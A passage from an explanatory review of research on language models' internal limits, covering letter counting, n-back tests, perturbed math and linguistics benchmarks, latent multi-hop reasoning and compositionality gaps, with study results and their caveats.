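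Dai and Fan also classified 697 chains of thought that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model counted a list it was writing itself, and one such list reached 1,000 before the model identified the mistake. Another model, with a capacity of 132, stopped counting at 93 and then correctly answered 198. Chains of thought may not show the real computation, and some providers release only summaries of them. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) had already found that step-by-step counting broke down on long inputs, where the working included imaginary items and claims to have run code.

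Sequence length only partly explains the counting failures. Claude Sonnet 5 counts to 89 but can follow a shuffled chain of about 300 links, in which each word points to the next. Each link has a name that the model can write down and find again. When Dai and Fan asked it to copy the string of letters, it succeeded up to 448 items and then began to add extra ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied correctly up to 420 items and then left out blocks of 50 or more. A letter-counting program would therefore not help with longer strings if the model had to retype the input.

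### Whether other tasks share the limit

Psychologists test whether two tasks use the same limited resource by having people do both at once. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, in which people check a calculation such as (3 × 4) + 11 = 20 and memorise the word that follows it.

Dai and Fan placed a second task before the letters and asked the models for both answers. In single scans, a rule that changed a row of digits lowered counting capacity by 36 per cent in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28 per cent in Claude Sonnet 5. They then scanned each condition five times, and the table shows the average capacities, including those for two controls that add text but little work.

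| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Control: grid with its answer printed | 324 | 88 |
| Control: reading question | 367 | 85 |
| Following a chain of links | 332 | 63 |
| Applying a rule to a row | 387 | 87 |
| Applying a rule to a grid | 291 | 84 |

The effect of the row rule disappeared. The grid rule lowered Gemini's capacity compared with counting alone (*p* = 0.03), but not reliably compared with the printed grid. Even if no task had any effect, testing three tasks on two models would also give about a 17 per cent chance of at least one result this extreme.

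The chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to between 62 and 64 in all five scans. But this does not support a shared store for things the model cannot write down, because a model can write down its place in the chain. Dai and Fan had first included the chain as a control for that reason. The grid rule, which should have competed with counting, lowered Claude's capacity no more than the controls did, though Claude solved only 65 per cent of the grids. The experiment does not show whether the tasks share a resource or interfere in some other way.

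Dai and Fan hypothesize more broadly that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary that every step changes and no single token records. If so, counting capacity should predict performance on long tasks. Among 24 models, it correlates with METR's time horizon at 0.74 after adjustment for general capability. They found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, but it holds after correction for that screening. It is less clear whether counting improves predictions of the horizon for models from a new company, since the interval for the improvement includes zero.

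They also asked models to track four objects through a series of swaps. Without reasoning, tracking and counting capacity correlated at 0.66 across 22 models, but at 0.31 when Anthropic's five models were excluded. With reasoning on, tracking capacity rose in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity barely changed. The two limits may be related when a model answers immediately, but written notes affect them very differently.

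### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan looked for the count in six open-weight models using probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from internal activations. Up to the capacity limit, the best probe for each model, reading activations at the last prompt token, gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy was usually highest in the early layers.

Past the limit, the reading from the early layers still rose with the true count, but at less than about half the rate below the limit, and in one model it hardly rose at all. The reading from the last layer fell as the count grew. The early layers therefore keep a signal that does not reach the output, but it indicates the count only roughly. Past the limit, no probe gave the exact count more than 11 per cent of the time, which is less often than the models' own answers were right.

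A readable quantity may play no part in the answer, so Dai and Fan also edited the activations:

| What they changed | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|
| The readable count at the last prompt token | Almost always nothing |
| All last-layer activations at that token, replaced with those from another string | It took the first token of the other string's answer |
| The running count at every item, about halfway up the layers | It moved in three of six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of the shift |
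| The activations of the last 8 to 12 items, replaced with those from another string | Three models often continued from the other string's count |

In the last experiment, gpt-oss-20b continued from exactly the right place in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. These models seem to keep a running count across the items and read it at the items before passing an answer to the final token. Past the limit, shifting the running count had almost no effect, so the failure begins before the model writes its answer.

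*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) places the fault later in the model. It tested five small models from 2024 on counting how many times the word "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, and the 3B version always answered 14. Probes could read the correct count at every layer after the first input step, but a feed-forward block 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the layers produced the wrong number. The 3B model answered correctly when commas separated the words, so its mistake at ten was not caused by a limit on how far it could count.

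Removing the block's output did not reliably correct the count. In the 1B model, the answer for ten apples stayed at 8. When Venkatesh replaced the output in the 3B model with its average from a different counting task, the model counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly but answered 11 for 10 and 13 for 12. The probes are also weaker evidence than they look, because a longer list always meant a higher count. A probe could succeed by detecting the length of the prompt, even if the model had not counted anything. Dai and Fan addressed this by mixing other items into the string, and found that count and length had nearly separate representations.

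Dai and Fan cite two related findings. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), models encoded the character count in early layers, but their last feed-forward blocks suppressed it. *Understanding counting mechanisms in large language and vision-language models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) found an internal counter that updates with each item and relies on the separators as a shortcut. This reliance on separators may help explain why changing them can impair counting so much.

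According to Venkatesh, later work by Hasani's group shows that a model's depth limits how far it can count. But depth does not seem to explain where current models fail. Of Dai and Fan's six open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B has the most layers (80) but the lowest capacity (32), while Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers and a capacity of 75. Training has removed some of the failures on short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

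### N-back and the question of what the model is doing

In the n-back task, which Cowan excluded from his estimates of human memory, the test-taker judges whether each item matches the one *n* places earlier. In the sequence k, t, k, the last letter is a match for 2-back but not for 1-back. Raising *n* is supposed to increase the load on memory.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the n-back test in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its working-memory capacity was about three, similar to a person's. *Instruction Capacity* adds that rewording the instructions did not remove the limit.

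Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that poor performance could come from doing the wrong task. They used the same sequences of 24 letters and began each trial with a complete worked example. At every step the model had to name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison, which showed which task it was doing. The table gives the share of steps at which it named the right one:

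| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When instructed to do 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B did 1-back instead, naming the immediately preceding letter almost every time. It still preferred 1-back answers after seeing the example. Hu and Lewis then gave it four-letter practice sequences and corrected each mistake, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. Four letters are a light load, so its 2-back score is evidence of almost nothing about its memory.

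Gemma 2 27B usually began by doing the right task and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis filled its earlier replies with 1-back answers, it went on to give more 1-back answers. Its average score therefore reflects both correct answers and repetition of its own earlier mistakes. GPT-3.5 performed at about the same level, so Gong and colleagues' result may have a similar cause. However, Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding the task accounts for part of the poor performance.

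Llama 3.1 70B, which did understand the task, had no sharp limit near three. At 10-back, it still named the right letter 57 per cent of the time, and this rose to 72 per cent when it was given worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back. Its "identical" or "different" answers were correct more often, 72 per cent of the time without those examples and 85 per cent with them, but always answering "different" would score 67 per cent because only eight of the 24 letters match.

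Even this gradual decline may not measure storage, because the model can look up the earlier letters in its input. In one trial, a part of Qwen 2 72B's attention put 72 per cent of its weight on the correct earlier letter, which looks like a lookup by position. The two Llama models had no comparably focused attention. Accuracy also improved markedly, even in the weakest models, when Hu and Lewis had the models recite all the recent letters at each step. People taking a normal n-back test would not have time for this kind of rehearsal.

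All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do far better on at least one other memory test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports scores of 1.00 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro at two levels of a spatial working-memory task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 and 0.48 at the same levels, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 0.26 at both. As with n-back, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the weaker models ran out of memory or failed to follow the task.

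## Removing recall and familiar patterns from the questions

Counting letters requires almost no knowledge, so a model has little to recall, but most reasoning problems resemble something in the training text. Testers can change such a problem so that its logic stays the same but remembered answers and habits no longer help, for example by replacing numbers or names, rewriting the symbols, or altering a rule. They can also discard questions that a model could answer without the step they want to test.

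If a model scores lower after testers change the questions, they usually conclude that recall contributed to the original score. This follows only if the changed questions are no harder than the originals.

### New numbers in old problems

In one problem from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, a woman gathers 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. A model that has seen the problem can answer 18 without calculating anything. Changing the number of eggs she bakes with from four to six makes the correct answer $14, so a model that repeats the remembered answer gets it wrong.

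In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues used hand-made templates to vary GSM8K problems in this way and called the result *GSM-Symbolic*. Common models scored lower when the numbers changed or the problem included irrelevant information, as Malek, Ge and colleagues recount in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates the method. It starts with a short program that solves the problem and whose variables are the quantities in the story. It changes a value or adds a line, then runs the program to get the new answer. If the change needs new wording, GPT-4o writes it and then translates the new problem back into code, which must give the same answer as the modified program.

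The tested models came from the GPT, Llama and Phi families and could write out their reasoning. Most scored about 95 per cent on the original problems, and nearly all lost around ten points when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant fact lowered scores less, especially for the larger models.

Recall may not account for all ten points. A manual check found that 3.3 per cent of the problems with new numbers were faulty, which could explain up to a third of the drop. Random numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Multiplying 37 by 13 takes more work than multiplying 9 by 2, though each counts as one operation. Xu and colleagues found that models did worse on changed problems even when the number of operations was the same, but this comparison does not account for how hard each operation is.

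Their programming test, which asks for the output of a short Python function with no arithmetic, mostly avoids this difficulty. Changing a value or a piece of text in the function should hardly affect the work needed to answer, but accuracy still fell. Xu and colleagues consider this a particularly strong sign that the original questions had leaked into training. However, one of their changes replaces text with random characters, which a tokenizer usually splits into more tokens than ordinary words.

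OpenAI's o1 held up better than the older models in their study. But newer models still score lower when familiar problems change, as GPT-5 did on Gao and colleagues' modified school math problems.

### Altered rules and puzzles made easy

Changing a rule makes remembered answers misleading. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. Wu and colleagues used counterfactual tasks of this kind in 2023. A lower score on these tasks is hard to interpret, because the solver has to suppress the usual rule as well as apply the new one.

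Xu and colleagues' hardest changes raise the same issue. They keep the original egg problem and add a sentence at the end, such as an instruction to assume that the woman bakes with six eggs. The solver then has to notice that two statements conflict and decide which one applies, although Lawrence writes in *A Ladder of Reasoning* that the changed problems are designed to be no harder for someone who uses the correct strategy.

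Models did worse on three-operation problems with an added sentence than on original problems with seven operations, so the number of operations does not explain the drop. The models may have done worse partly because they had not been shown how to treat the added sentence. Most did significantly better when the worked examples in the prompt included problems with an added sentence as well as originals.

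Malek and colleagues made the questions easier instead. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematical insight. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

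They simplified 97 puzzles in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94 per cent of the originals but only 63 per cent of the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75 to 20 per cent, and o3 from 88 to 74. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain failures on questions this easy. In 22 of the 97 cases, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer. Even when it answered the chameleon question correctly, it reused the original proof. The proof no longer ruled out a single colour, so o1 concluded that one was possible, without using the simpler argument that the chameleons could pair off.

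Malek and colleagues then gave 64 of the easy puzzles a new story. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models they tested:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
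| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better with the new story, so the familiar wording caused some of the failures. It did not cause all of them, since o1 still missed 41 per cent of questions with supposedly obvious answers. Language models drafted the new stories, which may have made the stories easier for models to follow. o3 scored no lower on the easy versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals.

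### Familiar languages in a new spelling

Changing the spelling of a language can keep a model from using what it knows about the language while leaving the grammar intact. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respells the languages in 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in another language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and use them to translate more.

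A model that knows the language can answer without reasoning from the examples. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve a problem, GPT-4o still translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

Swapping letters at random could make a problem unsolvable, so experts wrote swapping rules for each problem. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. *Ev* (house) becomes *evsiz*, and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. Swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* turns these words into *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. Swapping only *e* and *o* would produce *ovsiz* and leave *tuzsuz* unchanged, which breaks up the pairs of similar vowels that the rule depends on.

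Khouja and colleagues made up to six respelled versions of each problem, giving 6,995 short questions including the originals. They also removed the names of the languages. Only exact matches counted as correct. The leading models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems, but the best score on the respelled ones was 0.48, from GPT-5. GPT-5's score on the respelled problems ranged from 0.81 at the easiest level to about 0.3 at the hardest.

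To test whether respelling stops models from answering from knowledge, two models were given the questions without the examples, so that reasoning alone could not solve them. GPT-4o scored 0.08 with the original spelling and 0.02 with the new one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05 and 0.03. Both scored 0.01 on the respelled questions when easily guessed answers, such as digits and yes or no, were excluded. Respelling therefore removed most of what GPT-4o could answer from knowledge. GPT-5 probably knows more about these languages, but it was not included in this test.

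Khouja and colleagues also obtained five problems from 2025 before they appeared online. With the new spelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on these fell from 0.25 to 0.15, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.20. The models could not have memorised the answers, so the drop must have another cause. The new spelling may have kept them from using their knowledge of the languages, or it may have been harder to work with.

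When Khouja and colleagues counted only GPT-5's worst result across the versions of each problem, its score fell to 0.29. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But the worst of several results will be below the average even if all the versions are equally hard. For example, a model with an independent 50 per cent chance on each of six versions gets all six right only once in 64 attempts on average.

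### Whether unfamiliar symbols add load

Unfamiliar symbols can make a task harder even when it requires no factual knowledge. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula. On the most deeply nested formulas, replacing single-letter names with equally meaningless random strings of 20 characters lowered o1's score from 75 to 62 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80 to 62. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score stayed at 82. Malek and colleagues suggest that scores dropped because models have seen many more formulas with letters, and because long strings take up several tokens and so are harder to copy.

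Khouja and colleagues tested how unfamiliar spelling affects people's scores. They gave 172 adults who spoke only English one of six easy problems, in either the original or a new spelling. The group with the new spelling scored 5.8 percentage points lower (*p* = 0.059). The languages included Warlpiri and Umbrian, which the participants almost certainly did not know, so the difference, if real, must come from the spelling itself.

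On the same six problems, the models lost about eight points on average, but the reasoning models lost only about as much as the people did. So there is no sign that the reasoning models relied on knowledge of these languages. But the comparison is imprecise because many participants scored close to zero. It also provides little evidence about languages that models know well.

To test the effect of tokenisation, Khouja and colleagues changed how Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, received the words:

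| How the model received the words | Original spelling | New spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| A dash between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One token per character | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Splitting the words did not help with the new spelling, so Khouja and colleagues doubt that tokenisation alone explains the drop in scores. But it greatly reduced the difference between the two spellings, which suggests that ordinary tokens give the original spelling much of its advantage. They may help the model use what it knows about the language, or simply be easier to process. Aya's scores are too low to settle this.

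The effect of respelling also depended on the language. The average drop was 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems, and at the two hardest levels, languages with more speakers generally had larger drops. Losing the use of prior knowledge about a language would produce this pattern, because models know more about widely spoken languages. But tokenizers also tend to have longer tokens for these languages, so respelling disrupts their tokenization more. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the drop for respelled words that take up the same number of tokens as the originals.

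### Two facts with no shortcut between them

Testers can filter out factual questions that allow shortcuts instead of rewriting them. They use this approach to study latent multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two or more facts without writing down the intermediate fact.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model can write that the performer is John Lennon and then name Yoko Ono, but often fails when it has to answer immediately. If models cannot combine even two facts internally, they may need written reasoning for complex plans that could cause serious harm.

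A correct answer does not prove that the model combined the facts. Yoko Ono's name often appears near the title of the song, so a model could connect the two without identifying Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) sets out to exclude such questions. One of its examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate fact is her birth year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But a model might give that answer because Johansson is American, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

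The researchers generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database, leaving out those whose starting point gives away the intermediate fact. For example, the name "University of Washington" makes it obvious that the university is in the United States. They then searched 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any document, which left 7,232 questions.

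The next filter depends on the model. Yang and colleagues remove the name and ask where the Olympics took place "in the year the person was born". If the model still gives the right answer, they drop the question for that model, because it may have been guessing. They also drop cases in which the model writes down the intermediate fact or lists several possible answers. From the remaining questions, they calculate

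latent composability = combined questions answered correctly / combined questions for which the model knows both facts.

Dividing by this number avoids counting missing knowledge as a failure to combine facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 per cent and GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent, the best results among 41 models. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it scored 92.8 per cent.

Scores differed greatly between types of question. When the intermediate fact was a country, Claude scored 82.6 per cent and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent, but when it was a year, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. Years account for 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries for only 166, so the overall scores almost entirely reflect performance on years. The filters contributed to this imbalance by removing a larger share of some types of question than others.

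Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the intermediate fact is a country because their training text more often presents or combines facts about countries. A person's name may also hint at a country, which narrows the possible answers, but it rarely hints at a year of birth. The researchers also found the intermediate fact in one model's activations more often when it was a country. An earlier study of activations, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), found that larger models were better at identifying the intermediate fact but not at using it.

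Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured the effect of their precautions by making a similar set of questions without those precautions. The average score on this set was about three times as high. They also checked an older collection of questions about celebrities and found that, for 85 per cent of the questions, the starting point and answer appeared together in public training text.

### What closed training data hides

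Most developers do not publish their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a substitute. A starting point and an answer that never appear together in them may still appear together in a company's private data. Developers may also train on text generated from a database such as Wikidata, and that text could state the combined fact directly. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the models did so badly without written reasoning, but that argument is much weaker for countries, where the best models succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. However, the high scores for some types of question persisted when Yang and colleagues used Google Search to extend their check to the whole web.

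OLMo 7B allows a stricter check because all of its training text is public, in training order. Yang and colleagues examined 557 versions of the model saved during training. They found 110 questions for which it could recall both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned the separate facts first. The starting point and the answer never appeared together in a training sequence, so the model could not have learned a direct link from such text. This is good evidence that even a small model can sometimes combine facts internally, though it did so on only about an eighth of the questions.

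Without access to the training data, testers can teach a model new facts, or they can put invented facts in the prompt.

### Facts in the prompt and facts from memory

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests three recent open-weight models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off. The models had to follow a chain of linked facts. The paper compares tests where the facts were in the prompt, mixed in with 16 other chains, with tests where the models had to recall them.

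| Source of the facts | Two links | Six links |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 37–64% | at most 12% |
| Prompt, with invented names | at least 94% | 29% for Kimi, chance for the other two |
| Prompt, with real names | not given | 36–71% |

The models could recall every fact in the chains, so their failures with remembered facts came from combining them. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models answered correctly on chains of up to three links at least 94 per cent of the time. Their difficulty with two remembered facts therefore does not show that a forward pass is too shallow for two steps. Retrieving a fact from the weights probably takes more layers than reading it from the prompt, or the layers that store the second fact may come too early for the model to use them.

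The results for six links show how much invented names can change a score. With real names, the models could use both the prompt and their memory, and they did better than with either alone. Some of this advantage may come from shortcuts between the two ends of a chain. Real names may also make the other chains easier to rule out. For instance, a French politician is unlikely to belong to a chain about Japanese films.

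Some models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a test that gives three people's birth years, matches each of three other people to one of them by birth year, and asks when someone in the second group was born. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and changing the wording or the answer format did not help. Larger models also fail on some tasks of this kind. The three models in *ImplicitHop* could name a direct neighbour of a point in an artificial network at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent.

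### GPT-6 Astra's longer chains

GPT-6 Astra can combine more remembered facts than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests in September 2026 compared the two models on 24 new prompts. One question asked for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. A longer version identified the grain through a country's flag and national drink. Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once.

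Another set of prompts extended a chain one step at a time. The shortest asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The longer versions replaced Belgrade with a description:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
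| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The person who wrote the prompts estimates that Astra can follow at most about four or five links when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and that Sol can follow two or three. He suspects looping helps Astra, because a repeated layer would give it another chance to retrieve a fact after working out which one it needs.

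These tests lack some of Yang and colleagues' controls. They do not establish that each model knew every separate fact, so Sol may have failed partly because it did not know which capital is farthest downstream. They also do not check whether a model could guess the answer from part of the question. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so there are about seven likely elements, and a random guess among them would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Astra's four correct answers in 20 attempts at the longest version could therefore have come from guessing.

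Astra's gains extend beyond questions about remembered facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on several kinds of serial reasoning task, including puzzles and a lookup task with several links. The limit of four or five links was measured on questions about remembered facts, so it may not be a general limit on the number of steps Astra can take without writing them out.

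## Splitting a task into parts to find which part fails

Testers can split arithmetic problems, puzzles and longer tasks into parts and test each part alone, just as they test the separate facts in a chain. They then use the results to predict the score on the whole task. An actual score below the prediction suggests that combining the parts adds its own difficulty, such as holding one result while working out the next.

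### What the parts predict

The usual prediction assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. If a model gets the first part right 90 per cent of the time and the second part 80 per cent, it should get both right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time. An actual score of 60 per cent would be 12 points below the prediction.

For a task of *n* steps, each with the same chance of success *p*, the prediction is *p*^*n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length *H* at which a model finishes with probability *s*:

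*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. A short test would barely detect this improvement of 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the task the model can finish half the time ten times as long. So a model that usually fails beyond 69 steps may just have a small chance of error at every step, rather than be reaching a capacity limit.

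However, errors are often not independent. Suppose the model that scores 90 per cent on the first part and 80 per cent on the second takes 100 two-part tasks. It should complete 80 if the ten tasks on which it fails the first part are among the 20 on which it fails the second, but only 70 if the two groups do not overlap. Parts of the same problem tend to be hard together, so 80 is the more realistic prediction. An actual score of 72 would then be eight points too low, even though it equals the product of the two scores.

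*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) studies language models using computation graphs, which show how the parts of a task depend on one another. Each point in a graph is an intermediate result, and arrows lead to it from the results needed to calculate it. To find 47 × 36, for example, a solver can calculate 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 in either order, but needs both before adding them to get 1,692. If a model writes 272 for the first product and 1,682 for the total, the graph shows that its only mistake was in the first product, because 272 + 1,410 is 1,682.

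The graph describes the tester's method, which may not be the model's. A model that calculates 47 × 36 as 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 uses neither of the two products in the graph. Its score on those products would then poorly predict its score on the whole problem.

### Pairs of questions

Press and colleagues (2023) named the compositionality gap, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as a model's failure on two-step questions when it knows both separate facts. Testers usually take the combined questions whose parts a model gets right and report the share it gets wrong. The latent composability score in the previous section instead reports the share it gets right, and adds filters for shortcuts.

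Random errors can create such a gap even if combining the parts adds no difficulty. For example, a model might have a 90 per cent chance of getting any first part right and an 80 per cent chance of getting any second part right, independently on each attempt. If the tester keeps only the questions on which the model got both parts right once, it will still get only 72 per cent of the combined versions right, an apparent gap of 28 percentage points. Testers can avoid this by testing each part several times and keeping only the questions whose parts the model reliably gets right.

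Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), however, reports that the average gap over four tasks fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent in the largest (405 billion), though there was no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Small models from 2025 still show a large gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered every separate question in 20 two-fact chains but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. The three models in that study often gave the intermediate fact as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

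*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to school mathematics and let the models write out their reasoning. The test, Compositional GSM, has 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems, and in each pair the answer to the first problem becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem is to count the female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, is the size of Peter's locker in the second problem, which is to find the size of Timothy's. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48.

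Hosseini and colleagues subtracted the product of the two separate scores from the score on the pairs. Because each pair joins two unrelated problems, the assumption of independence is more reasonable here than for two steps of one problem. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points:

| Model family | Larger or more expensive model | Shortfall | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
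| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro | 5.8 | Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 2.6 | 7B | 21.9 |

Most models did about as well on the second problems with changed numbers as on the originals, so memorised answers do not explain the shortfall. The extra text caused part of it. Several models solved the first problem less often when the second was printed below it, although the first does not depend on the second. They overlooked words such as "each" or "per month". Testing a problem alone removes most of the work of selecting relevant information, so the accuracy predicted from separate tests is too high. The shortfall therefore reflects difficulty in reading the longer text as well as in combining the problems.

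Hosseini and colleagues separated these effects for four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. Adding an unrelated first problem hardly affected the models' scores on the second. The models did worse on the second problem when it needed the answer to the first, even when they had already got that answer right. By then the answer was written in their own reasoning, and they only had to substitute it for X. This takes very little memory, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation.

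The size of the gap also depended on training. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on solutions to single GSM8K problems, its scores on both single problems and pairs rose during the first 100 steps. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had fallen. The architecture had not changed, so the model had probably become too specialised in problems of the usual form. Asking for a Python program instead of an explanation in words raised Llama 3 8B's score on pairs by 69 per cent, though running the program also does the arithmetic for the model.

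GPT-4o was already so close to the prediction that Compositional GSM is of little use for testing stronger models. Models still struggle with other combinations. *AgentCoMa* (2025) pairs a commonsense step with an arithmetic step and reports an average gap of 29 per cent, as large for reasoning models as for others. Reasoning helped more in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, where the gap fell from 49 per cent for GPT-4o to 18 per cent for o4-mini, and from 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 31 per cent for its reasoning counterpart, R1.

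*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) breaks harder mathematics problems into milestones. It tests the model on each milestone separately, then on the whole problem with a roadmap, and finally on the whole problem with both the roadmap and the milestone answers. On 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, the model could reach every milestone separately but failed the whole problem even with this help. Supplying the answers should spare the model most of the work of deriving and keeping track of them, so the remaining difficulty may be a step that no milestone covers, such as seeing how the results fit together. The roadmaps match what models write on their own, which makes an unfamiliar route a less likely cause of the failures.

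### Supplying the plan and the facts

In most of these tests, the model has to decide what to do as well as do it. Sinha and colleagues supply both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total, without writing out any reasoning. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

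One study tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even for the best, Qwen3 32B, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counted only once. The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors.

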